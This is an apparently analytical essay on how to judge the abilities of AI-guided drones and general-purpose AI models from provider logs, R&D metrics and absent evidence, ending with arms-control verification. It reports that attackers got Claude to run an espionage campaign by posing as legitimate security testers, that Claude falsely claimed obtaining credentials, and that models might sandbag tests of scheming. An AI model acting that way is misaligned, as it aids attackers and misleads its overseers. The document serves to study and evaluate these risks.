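Ukraine's small attack drones present almost the opposite problem. There is a clear reason why AI guidance should help them, but the data are poor. Jamming often cuts a pilot's radio link, and inexperienced pilots miss even without jamming. Software that takes over the steering helps with both. In March 2025 CSIS reported that autonomous navigation, which includes steering a drone over the final stretch to its target, had raised success rates from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

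CSIS describes the drones as three to four times more likely to succeed, but its own ranges imply an improvement by a factor of between 3.5 (from 20 to 70 percent) and eight (from 10 to 80 percent). The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with defence manufacturers, some of whom sell this technology. The figures look more like experienced people's estimates than a count of sorties.

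The starting success rate is also in dispute. The Christian Science Monitor quotes a Ukrainian official who said in July 2024 that the success rate of most units flying these drones had fallen to 30 to 50 percent, and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10 percent. The official mainly blamed jamming. A drone that succeeds 70 to 80 percent of the time succeeds about one and a half to two and a half times as often as most units. The factor is seven or eight only in comparison with beginners. Both figures could be right, since guidance probably helps beginners much more than experts. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

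The same official predicted in 2024 that AI guidance could achieve hit rates of around 80 percent. The success rate CSIS reported eight months later is very close to this. The forecast may have been right, but people who expect 80 percent may also remember their results as about 80 percent, which is another reason to want the sortie counts.

A success may not mean the same thing for both kinds of drone. According to CSIS, the AI-guided strikes were not very precise, and Ukrainian forces expected them to land within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a particular point. That may be enough against a group of soldiers or a supply dump, but if the older figures counted only direct hits, the new figures would look better even if the drones were no better.

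The flights counted may also differ. A manufacturer could in good faith leave out drones that crashed or lost contact before they found anything to lock on to, because its product controls only the last part of the flight.

The guided drones may also have had better crews or easier targets. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. With only one guided drone for every 200 others, commanders could reserve them for selected units or for vehicles that stand out from the background. But they could also have sent them where jamming was worst, and a simple comparison would then understate the benefit of guidance.

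Ukraine could settle most of this fairly cheaply with a randomized trial. Its manufacturers sell guidance software on separate small chips that fit several kinds of drone. A unit could install the chips on a randomly chosen half of its drones and send both halves with the same pilots against the same kinds of target. Commanders would have to record every launch and use one definition of a hit. If the guidance works mainly by defeating jamming, the difference in hit rates should be large on heavily jammed parts of the front and small elsewhere.

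Some improvement is very likely because the explanation fits the main cause of failure well, but the size of the jump is uncertain. Even a confirmed rise to 80 percent would be evidence only of better steering, not of autonomous targeting. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, notes that developers can train fairly limited machine-learning programs for narrow tasks such as homing and locking on to a target.

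## Tracking dangerous abilities of general-purpose models

Analysts can agree on what to count for a drone's guidance program because it does one task. This is harder for a general-purpose AI model, which can tidy a spreadsheet, search a company's network for weak passwords or design an experiment. A new version may add a dangerous ability along with many harmless ones, and often only the company that runs the model has records of how people use it.

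### What a provider can see

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run their models on computers they control, so they can see which account sent a request, what the user typed, what the model answered and which tools it called. When an agent runs a command on a customer's machine, the output normally goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. This lets the provider follow an agent through a network almost command by command. But if a user asks for a program in a chat window and copies it elsewhere, the provider doesn't learn whether anyone ran it. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its June Economic Index that it had lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside users' sessions.

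A provider also has logs only for its own models, and an attacker may plan with one company's model and write code with another's. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, leave no provider logs when people run them privately. If misuse falls on one service, the users may have moved to another service or to an open-weight model.

The number of accounts can also differ from the number of people using them. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes a hacktivist who used stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying account to the provider. It also describes operators affiliated with Alibaba who used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training Alibaba's models.

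Anthropic says that two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. The forwarded material included surveillance footage from a user probably affiliated with the Chinese army. An outsider testing DeepSeek's service could also mistake Claude's better answers for a sudden improvement in DeepSeek's own model.

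### The 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tried to use a provider's records to measure danger. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned other accounts in the same period, but only these had enough detail to analyse.

Anthropic summarised each account's activity, extracted the attack techniques from the summary and matched them to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the US organisation MITRE. The catalogue sorts techniques under 14 "tactics", or stages of an attack, from scouting a target to damaging it. The matching produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, or just under 17 observations per account. The median account used 16 different techniques, so each observation seems to record that an account used a technique, regardless of how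 many times.

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 69 percent developed tools, usually malware, and 65 percent worked on disguising files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used Claude for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network).

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three components: the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Security analysts more often multiply such factors, because an attack that lacks one of them will fail. Guru and colleagues added them so that a worrying case would remain visible even if one component was zero or unknown. Their example is a beginner who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a program that can spread by itself.

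As an invented example, suppose each component runs from 0 to 1 and all three count equally. The beginner might score 0 for threat, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0.9 for potential impact. Multiplying gives 0, while adding and rescaling gives 60 out of 100. The added score ranks cases by how much attention they deserve, but it no longer predicts whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second. If the accounts divide about evenly between the halves, the 95 percent interval for the increase is about 16 to 29 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

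### Did the model become more dangerous?

The rise could still have come from the way Anthropic found and chose the accounts. Suppose the mix of malicious users never changed, and the study included 40 percent of both the riskier accounts and the others in the first half. If it then included 75 percent of the riskier accounts and 30 percent of the others in the second half, the riskier share would rise from 33.5 to about 56 percent. To explain the rise this way, the inclusion rate for riskier accounts would have had to grow by a factor of about two and a half relative to the rate for the others.

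That is a large shift, but Anthropic was improving its detection of this kind of user at the time. After discovering a major espionage campaign in September 2025, it improved its hacking classifiers, which flag suspicious requests, and began to develop early detection for autonomous attacks. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Classifiers also feed into the risk score, so a new classifier might score the same behaviour higher.

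Another possibility is that more dangerous people started using Claude. With the invented equal weights, a user who scores 0.2 for threat, 0.4 for the model's contribution and 0.3 for impact gets 30 points. A user who scores 0.8 for threat and asks for the same help gets 50, even though the model does nothing different.

Guru and colleagues tested part of this explanation by removing users' technical skill from the score. The ranking of the 832 accounts hardly changed (rank correlation 0.96, where 1 means an identical order). If more skilled users had caused most of the rise, removing skill would probably have changed the order more. But the threat component reflects intent as well as skill. Anthropic could address this by publishing the two half-year percentages for the model's contribution alone.

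The study also compares periods of time instead of versions of Claude. Several versions were in use during the year, and 80 percent of the accounts used Claude Code, which Anthropic was also changing. Even a real increase in the model's contribution could come from a better model, better scaffolding or users who had learned what to ask for.

The best evidence for a real change is the kind of work users requested. Searches for user accounts on a target's system rose by 8.9 percent from the first half to the second, and automated data theft rose by 6.2 percent, while tool development fell by 12 percent. This suggests that more of the detected users had already broken into a network and wanted help there. It doesn't establish that Claude had become better at helping them. A controlled test could check that by running the same requests from early 2025 through an old and a new version.

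### The campaign that looked ordinary

The espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 received the maximum score of 100. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations and that investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences.

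Counting techniques would not have singled out this group. It used 30, above the median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Its tools were also mostly standard and openly available. Unusually, Claude Code ran the tools, read the results and chose the next steps itself.

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for an AI agent choosing and carrying out a series of attack steps on its own. For example, one person might ask Claude three separate questions over a month and then scan a network, find a password and copy a database by hand, while an agent on another account does all three in an afternoon. Both accounts get the same three entries, because the catalogue doesn't record who chose each step or how quickly one followed another. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories for this behaviour. An analyst could already look for it in the logs by checking how often the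 next action depends on the last result with no message from a person in between.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's "tactical work" independently. It based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. Claude also took in far more data than it produced, which Anthropic interpreted as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a human.

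Anthropic doesn't define the unit behind this percentage, and Claude's share depends on the unit. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours on a database and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. Measured by time, Claude's share in these examples was between 86 and 99 percent. But people chose the targets and decided whether to start exploiting a weakness, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take, which makes this closer to a drone strike confirmed by a human than to an autonomous one. Measured by the number of major decisions, the human share would be much larger.

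Anthropic overstates the evidence when it writes that the pace of the requests "proves" the use of an autonomous model, because a fixed program can send requests just as fast. Transcripts of Claude adapting to what it found would be better evidence. Anthropic has them and describes such behaviour, but published no excerpts.

The logs also contained false claims of success. Claude sometimes reported obtaining credentials that turned out not to work, or presented public information as an important discovery. A count of the successes Claude reported would have overstated its ability. Confirming an intrusion requires evidence from outside the transcript, preferably from the victim.

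Critics wanted independent confirmation, and some suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the campaign's importance. The report gave them little to check because it named no victims and listed no internet addresses or malware fingerprints that other organisations could search for in their own records. Anthropic may have given these details to the authorities and the affected organisations, but that didn't help outside researchers.

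It is also hard to tell how much of the campaign reflected a gain in the model's ability. Anthropic compares the campaign with a June 2025 case in which people directed the attack much more closely, but the attackers and scaffolding also differed, so a better model is only one possible reason for the change. The campaign is good evidence that a 2025 model could carry out long stretches of a real intrusion with this scaffolding. An older model might have done some of the same work if someone had built the scaffolding for it.

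### Weapons, biology and the September cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, including conventional weapons development and biological misuse. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases, so an observer can't infer from their number how common such misuse is or whether it is growing.

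A provider's logs provide less evidence of outcomes for weapons and biology than for hacking. The transcript of an agent breaking into a server includes the server's reply. If someone asks for help with a drone or a pathogen, the transcript includes the request and the model's answer, but the flight or laboratory work happens elsewhere. Checking whether the help worked requires wreckage, laboratory records or a controlled trial.

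In a case from the report's hacking section, a group whose methods match those of Russian state espionage stole the software development kit for a Ukrainian-linked target's drone vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built. It recovered a list of the parts, the suppliers and details of an unannounced product. The theft shows that the group acquired the design, but it is not evidence that the vision system of any Russian drone has improved. Examiners can, however, look for the same architecture in recovered drones, and if they found it, the theft would be a plausible source.

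Anthropic tries to estimate "uplift", meaning how much faster, larger and deeper an attacker's harm was with AI than it would have been without it. The logs show only the attack with AI, so investigators have to estimate what the same people would have achieved without it. In one case, criminals used AI agents for nearly all the work and took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. These tokens let software into an account without a password. The speed of the attack is well documented, but calculating the uplift would require knowing how long these criminals, or comparable ones, would have taken without AI.

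The same caution applies to discoveries. CyberScoop reports that a group including Chinese undergraduates used Claude to find more than a dozen "possible" zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker) in a month. The number of confirmed flaws would be better evidence of ability, because models can report flaws that don't exist.

Outsiders had more information to work with than in 2025. Anthropic named the Russian-linked group's malware and included technical indicators that defenders could search for. Microsoft had also published a report in July 2026 on the method the group used to reach hotel guests' devices, so outsiders could compare part of Anthropic's account with another company's records.

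Apart from one case of copying a model's answers to train another, all the misuse involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved the more capable Fable or Mythos. Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to perform harmful hacking tasks. The cases therefore provide very little evidence of what Mythos could do without those safeguards.

### Logs of AI doing AI research

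AI companies also watch for the less obvious danger that models will help develop their successors faster than people can make those successors safe. When a company uses its own models for this work, it is both provider and user, so it can see the original request, the agent's work and often what happened to the result. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published measures based on such records.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents working on their own completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

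OpenAI had explained its grading in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier read records of researchers' sessions with coding agents and judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI measured difficulty by the estimated time a person would need, and counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An analyst combining the September and November figures into one series therefore has to check that both treat human help the same way.

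Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that AI leads. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced this measure in September as one of three that the company wants to make public. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the measure uses a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. It found no area at level 5, where AI works with no person involved.

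Anthropic's own models rated its AI R&D work from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that no standard method exists.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 46% in October, 23% in March | 26% in August, under 1% in February |
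| What it counts | Two-to-four-hour tasks that agents complete on their own | Work that AI mostly does from a general instruction |
| Records used | Researchers' sessions with coding agents | Slack messages and other work records |
| Who judged | An AI classifier, by the method described in September | Anthropic's own models |
| Another possible cause of the rise | Researchers delegate different tasks | AI adds new work without taking over old work |

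The table's two percentages answer different questions, so nobody should conclude that OpenAI has automated more of its research than Anthropic.

### What else could have raised the figures

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement in its agents' results may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. The effect could be large, because success rates vary widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. If agents did only these two kinds of task and monitoring grew from 20 to 60 percent of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 36 to 57 percent without any improvement in the agents.

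OpenAI's own records give grounds for this worry. Its September post reported notable increases between January and August in the use of agents for monitoring runs and for technical help, which are among the tasks agents do best. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives a success rate of 72 percent for answering technical questions. But OpenAI also says that researchers now delegate more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. The rate rose for both lengths of task, so a real improvement seems likely, but we can't tell from the published figures how much of the 23 points it accounts for.

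Each researcher also ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per day in October, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae. Agents that spend longer on a task or try several approaches at once may succeed more often even if the model is the same. Similarly, an army that sends three drones at every truck instead of one may hit more trucks without having better drones.

A change in the grader could also raise the reported completion rate. Suppose agents actually complete 30 percent of tasks and the grader recognises every success. If it also accepts 5 percent of the failures, the reported rate will be 33.5 percent. If a newer grader accepts 20 percent of them, the rate will be 44 percent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct,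 so such grading errors are a real possibility.

Anthropic's figure has a different weakness. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects that measuring the fraction of work done by AI ignores how AI changes the work a company does. Suppose people lead 99 projects and AI leads one. Later, people lead the same 99 and AI leads 35, most of them small experiments that nobody would have bothered with before. AI's share has risen from 1 to 26 percent without replacing any human work. The new experiments may be valuable, but an observer can't tell how valuable from the share alone.

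The measure also depends on a threshold. If Claude was already close to leading many tasks in February, a small improvement or a slightly more generous rating could have moved a quarter of the work to level 4 within six months. Anthropic could make the change easier to interpret by publishing the share of work at every level for each month.

Neither company's figure covers all of research. OpenAI's grading leaves out tasks with no clear outcome, which may include some of the most important ones. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in August 2026, describes a test of such work in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. More than a hundred hours of log analysis showed that the agents had abandoned their ambitious ideas within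 a day and spent less than half of their budget for using AI models. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, but unlike a success rate, the logs show why the agents failed.

### Making the series comparable

If the companies published success rates for each kind and length of task, anyone could recalculate the overall rate using March's mix of tasks, as with the Tern's targets. The companies should also publish how many tasks they excluded, because a falling number of uncertain cases could change the rate by itself.

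A grader that becomes unreliable has to be replaced, but the new grader should first regrade several months of old records. Any difference between the two sets of grades then comes from the graders. Human researchers could check a random sample without knowing which model did the work or when. Knowing how often they disagree with the grader about failures would be especially useful, since agents that write convincingly may get undeserved credit.

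The best test of a change in the model itself would be to rerun a fixed set of past tasks with every new model, giving each model the same tools and the same amount of computing. The company would need to keep the solutions out of later training data, which could be difficult because they are part of its own code. The set would also become less representative as research changed, so the company would have to add new tasks while still running the old ones.

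METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) partly avoids the problem of delegated work by using test scores. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its finding that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Staff told METR that AI sped up research mostly by assisting people rather than by working alone. This is consistent with Anthropic's estimate that Claude collaborated on most work but led only a quarter of it.

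*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that outsiders still depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases for such evidence. Anthropic plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor its measures. These evaluators could regrade a random sample of the work records each month and publish how often their grades match those of Anthropic's models, without publishing the records.

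## Stating a finding, including what has not been seen

A single verified case, such as a confirmed break-in by an AI agent, shows that an ability exists. A lack of recorded cases is much weaker evidence that the ability doesn't exist. If nobody has recorded a Tern attacking at night without a pilot, it may be unable to, it may have done so where nobody was watching, or its owner may not have tried.

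*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) argues that the common saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is usually wrong. If a bear near a cabin would probably leave tracks in the snow, and someone looks and finds none, it is less likely that a bear visited. But they learn nothing if they never looked, or if a friend covers up any bear tracks, because they would see no tracks either way.

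### When silence counts

The absence of any record of a weapon or an AI model showing an ability is evidence that it lacks that ability if the owner or users had a reason to use the ability, its use would have left a trace, and someone was in a position to record the trace.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Terns can attack at night without a pilot. If they can, the analyst estimates an 80 percent chance that the owner would have used the ability by now, a 90 percent chance that its use would have left a recognisable trace, and a 70 percent chance that someone would have recorded the trace. The chance of evidence is then

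0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 ≈ 50%

so even if Terns have the ability, there is a 50 percent chance of silence. If they lack it, silence is certain, leaving aside false reports. By Bayes' rule the odds fall from 1 to 1 to about 1 to 2, and the probability that Terns have the ability falls from 50 to 33 percent.

If the defenders have infrared cameras along only part of the front, and the chance of recording a trace is 10 percent instead of 70, the probability that the owner has the ability falls only to 48 percent. Even if every attack left a trace and every trace was recorded, there would still be a 20 percent chance that an owner with the ability hadn't used it, so the probability could not fall below 17 percent.

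A bare statement of "no evidence" omits what a reader needs to interpret it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) quotes a 1988 CIA assessment that the agency had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth aircraft. From that sentence alone, a reader can't tell whether the CIA would have expected to see such a system if it existed.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, reports absence more carefully. The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* explains that the agency can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use if it has completed its evaluations and found no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities. The agency draws this conclusion only for states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, because only the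 two together give it enough information and access.

Many states with both agreements still don't get the full conclusion. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 states had both in force that year and that the IAEA drew the full conclusion for 75. For another 61, it concluded only that declared material had remained in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared.

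The agency can also decline to reach a conclusion. The IAEA (2026) told Iran in January that, without declarations and access, it would be unable to rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. It did not conclude that Iran had diverted any. An analyst of AI systems should likewise distinguish between looking and finding nothing and being unable to look.

### Abilities held in reserve

Owners sometimes hold an ability back on purpose. In peacetime, other countries record a radar's frequencies and pulse patterns so that their jammers will recognise it in a war. If the owner leaves some settings unused until then, other countries can't record them. The US military calls such settings wartime reserve modes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020) applies the term to communications, navigation aids, weapons and countermeasures as well as sensors. It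 defines them as characteristics and procedures that help if opposing commanders don't know or understand them, but that "could be exploited or neutralized if known in advance".

A jamming technique may stop working once the enemy learns about it, whereas a tank still works. Green and Long write that in the 1960s the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully and kept this secret. After a spy ring revealed the ability, the Soviets developed countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover some of it. However, a secret ability can't deter anyone, because nobody knows about it.

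Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal an ability if it could be duplicated and the opponent may struggle to counter it. An analyst can use this to guess what may be missing from the record. A jet engine makes a drone faster even when everyone knows about it, so Russia had little reason to hide the Geran-3's. A state has more reason to hide a program that recognises fuel trucks, because defenders who knew about it might be able to confuse it with a few plastic sheets.

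Software makes reserves cheaper. Military Embedded Systems' *Cognitive electronic warfare* explains that programmable digital radars can easily take on new behaviours, which are hard to add to fixed analog ones. DARPA, the US defence research agency, says this flexibility is a problem for airborne jammers that have to identify a radar before choosing a preprogrammed response. Isby (2022) reports in *Software-defined technology is 'democratising' electronic warfare, says DARPA official* that software has cut the cost of developing radars and jammers to thousands of dollars and could make libraries of known threats obsolete.

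A capability held in reserve may not be on the weapon if it is only software. If the Tern's owner keeps a night-attack program at its base until an offensive begins, wrecks from the previous month won't contain it. A special night camera is harder to hide, because the owner has to fit it to each drone in advance, and one of those drones may crash.

A program held back without testing may fail the first time it is used in smoke and against real camouflage, but testing it at the front gives the other side a chance to notice it. During a war, an owner who holds it back also gives up whatever it could have achieved in the meantime. After a year of heavy fighting, silence about a useful ability is therefore better evidence that it doesn't exist than it would be in peacetime.

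Faster countermeasures could also make reserves less valuable. DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme aims to let aircraft work out a response to an unfamiliar radar in real time. If it succeeds, an unknown radar setting would give its owner a much shorter advantage.

The possibility of a reserve can also mislead analysts. The American Conservative's *Incompetently or Dishonestly, Iraq Evidence Was Skewed* quotes a Washington Post account of how US intelligence misjudged Iraq before the 2003 invasion. Leading analysts accepted evidence of illegal weapons at face value but dismissed evidence against them as skilful Iraqi deception. If analysts treat every failed search as proof that something is well hidden, no search can change their minds. In Stephens's example, the friend covers up any tracks, so the absence of tracks isn't evidence for or against a bear having come.

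### Untried abilities and misleading tests

General-purpose models can have abilities that don't appear in the logs, even though nobody has hidden them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a system that consistently provided bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. Ordinary use was unlikely to reveal this because few people write to chatbots in Morse code. Such untried abilities are part of the deployment overhang.

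The strength of the evidence that a model lacks an ability depends on how many times it tried to use that ability, not on how many requests it has answered. Suppose a model has answered a billion requests, but only 12 asked it to break into a certain kind of secure network, and it never succeeded. By the calculation behind the rule of three, 12 independent failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22 percent. If the model refused nine of those requests, it made only three real attempts, and the limit rises to 63 percent.

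A model may recognise a test and do badly on purpose, even if the evaluator asks it to try. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, or secretly work against its developers. One objection is that the argument assumes its conclusion. A model with even modest strategic awareness would have the means and the incentive to score badly on tests of that awareness, so its scores are only a lower limit on its ability. The review also finds that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully support the argument.

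*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves more generally that no behavioural test can detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one.

When tests can't rule out an ability, developers can take precautions without first establishing that it is present. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards.

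### Likelihood and confidence

A finding must separate two kinds of uncertainty: likelihood, which is how probable the claim is, and confidence, which is how good the evidence for that judgement is. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50 percent. By contrast, a person who knows nothing about two boxers may also give each a 50 percent chance of winning, but with low confidence, because learning that one has a broken hand would change the estimate completely.

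*Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), which the US Director of National Intelligence sets for all US intelligence agencies, forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A study from the National Intelligence University reports that such sentences had confused senior officials. It also finds that agencies' guidance bases confidence mainly on source quality. Some agencies also consider the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the potential for deception.

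The standards give each expression of likelihood a range:

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

ODNI also requires analysts to distinguish evidence from assumptions, assess plausible rival explanations and explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. Where appropriate, they should name signs that would change the judgement.

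A finding about software should also have an expiry date, counted from the newest evidence rather than the publication date. Suppose the Tern's owner changes its software every 75 days, about as often as Russia modifies the Geran, and the analyst doesn't know when the last change happened. There is then a 40 percent chance that 30-day-old evidence comes from an outdated version. If a laboratory takes six weeks to examine a wreck, the chance is 56 percent by the time the results arrive.

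A claim of absence needs a date. "Some Terns had this program in October" will still be true in ten years, but the next update could make "No Tern can attack at night" false.

### A model finding

The following finding is about an invented update, version 6 of the Tern's software. It gives separate verdicts on presence, function, scale and improvement.

> As of 20 November, some Terns almost certainly have a program that selects fuel trucks and attacks them without a person's confirmation. Our confidence in the evidence is high because two laboratories read the code independently. The program very likely works by day on open roads. Five Terns without radio links hit fuel trucks that had arrived after the drones took off, while four others circled and then crashed. The strongest rival explanation is that the owner knew where the trucks would stop and loaded the coordinates before launch. Our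 confidence is moderate because we observed only these nine flights from start to finish. Fewer than half of all Terns likely have the program. We found it in 9 of the 24 wrecks recovered since September, but our confidence is low because 20 of the wrecks came from only two of the front's five sectors. There is a roughly even chance that Terns with the program hit more trucks per sortie than piloted Terns do. The overall success rate rose from 20 to 30 percent between spring and autumn, but we moved half our guns away over the summer. Our confidence is low because we rarely know which version a Tern was using. We have not seen a Tern without a radio link attack at night, but this is weak evidence that Terns cannot do so because we have infrared cameras along only a tenth of the front. A hit on a truck whose movements nobody could have predicted would strengthen our judgement that the program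 works, and evidence that the owner knew the trucks' timetable would weaken it. This finding expires on 19 January, 75 days after the newest wreck came down, or sooner if we recover a newer version.

A week later, the defenders catch an informer who had been telling the Terns' owner when and where fuel trucks would stop. The informer's messages covered all five trucks that the Terns hit.

The analysts had put the probability that the program works at 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1. They think they would be six times as likely to find such messages if the program didn't work and the hits were preset strikes, so the odds fall to 9 to 6, a probability of 60 percent. The finding changes from "very likely" to "likely", and confidence drops from moderate to low because the five hits were the main evidence. The four drones that circled now matter more, since a drone with preset coordinates has little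 reason to circle.

The verdicts on presence and scale stay the same, because the code is still in the wrecks. The verdict on improvement changes, because a program that doesn't work can't hit more trucks than a pilot. If the probability of improvement was 50 percent before, it falls to 0.50 × 0.60/0.90, or 33 percent, so improvement is now unlikely. The revised finding should report both changes and give the informer's messages as the reason.

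### False alarms and missed gains

Analysts can miss an ability that exists or raise a false alarm about one that doesn't. They have made both mistakes about Iraq. The IAEA traces a series of reforms to the discovery in the early 1990s of a secret Iraqi nuclear weapons programme. In March 1995 its board said that the agency should verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Before the 2003 invasion, US intelligence agencies raised a false alarm. Time's *The intelligence community was dead wrong* reports that a presidential commission found they had been "dead wrong in almost all of" their prewar judgements.

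Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments deciding what to do about general-purpose AI. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The probability at which a finding justifies action depends on the action. In simple cases, a precaution is worth taking if the probability of the threat is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose covers for the fuel trucks cost $1 million and would prevent $10 million in losses if the Tern's program works. They are worth buying if the probability that it works is above 10 percent. A buried pipeline that costs $16 million and would prevent $20 million in losses is worth building only if that probability is above 80 percent.

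Both precautions were worthwhile on 20 November, when the probability was 90 percent, but a week later it had fallen to 60 percent and only the covers were still worthwhile. If analysts left the verdict at "very likely" for fear of missing a gain, the army might spend $16 million on a pipeline that the evidence no longer justifies.

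## Building these checks into agreements and law

An army can decide for itself whether a 60 percent chance that the Tern's program works justifies buying truck covers. States that want to limit such weapons by treaty have the harder task of agreeing in advance on what counts as a violation, which records each side must keep, who may read them, and how certain a state must be before it accuses another.

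### What different rules would need

Suppose the Tern's owner and its enemy have stopped fighting and want to limit such drones. The table compares four rules they might consider.

| Rule | What could prove a violation | What could show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| A person must control each attack | One genuine record of an attack that nobody ordered | Sealed records of the attacks and an independent count of them |
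| No drones that can choose their own targets | One wreck with a working program | Inspections of factories, depots and software |
| Attacks only within a set area and time | A strike outside the limits | Flight logs, and limits that the owner declared beforehand |
| No AI model above a set level of ability | One transcript of a model exceeding it | Tests of each model and an account of the computing used to train it |

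A duty of human control governs how a drone is used, so records of use are the natural evidence. Gubrud and Altmann designed their sealed recordings for this kind of rule. Reading the drone's software would add little, because even if a Tern can hunt trucks alone, a pilot may still control it on every flight.

A state can break a ban on possession by storing Tern drones without using them, which leaves no wreckage to examine. Field evidence can expose the violation if a drone crashes where others can recover it. To show that a state has no Terns, inspectors would have to visit its depots and examine its software, which armed forces are especially reluctant to allow.

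The wording of a definition can determine which kind of evidence matters. Government experts have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. On 4 September 2026 their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that their working description depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or main function, according to an automatic UN transcript. On this reading, a Tern with the search program would seem to count as an autonomous weapon even in an attack where a pilot picked the truck, and an examiner could classify it from a wreck.

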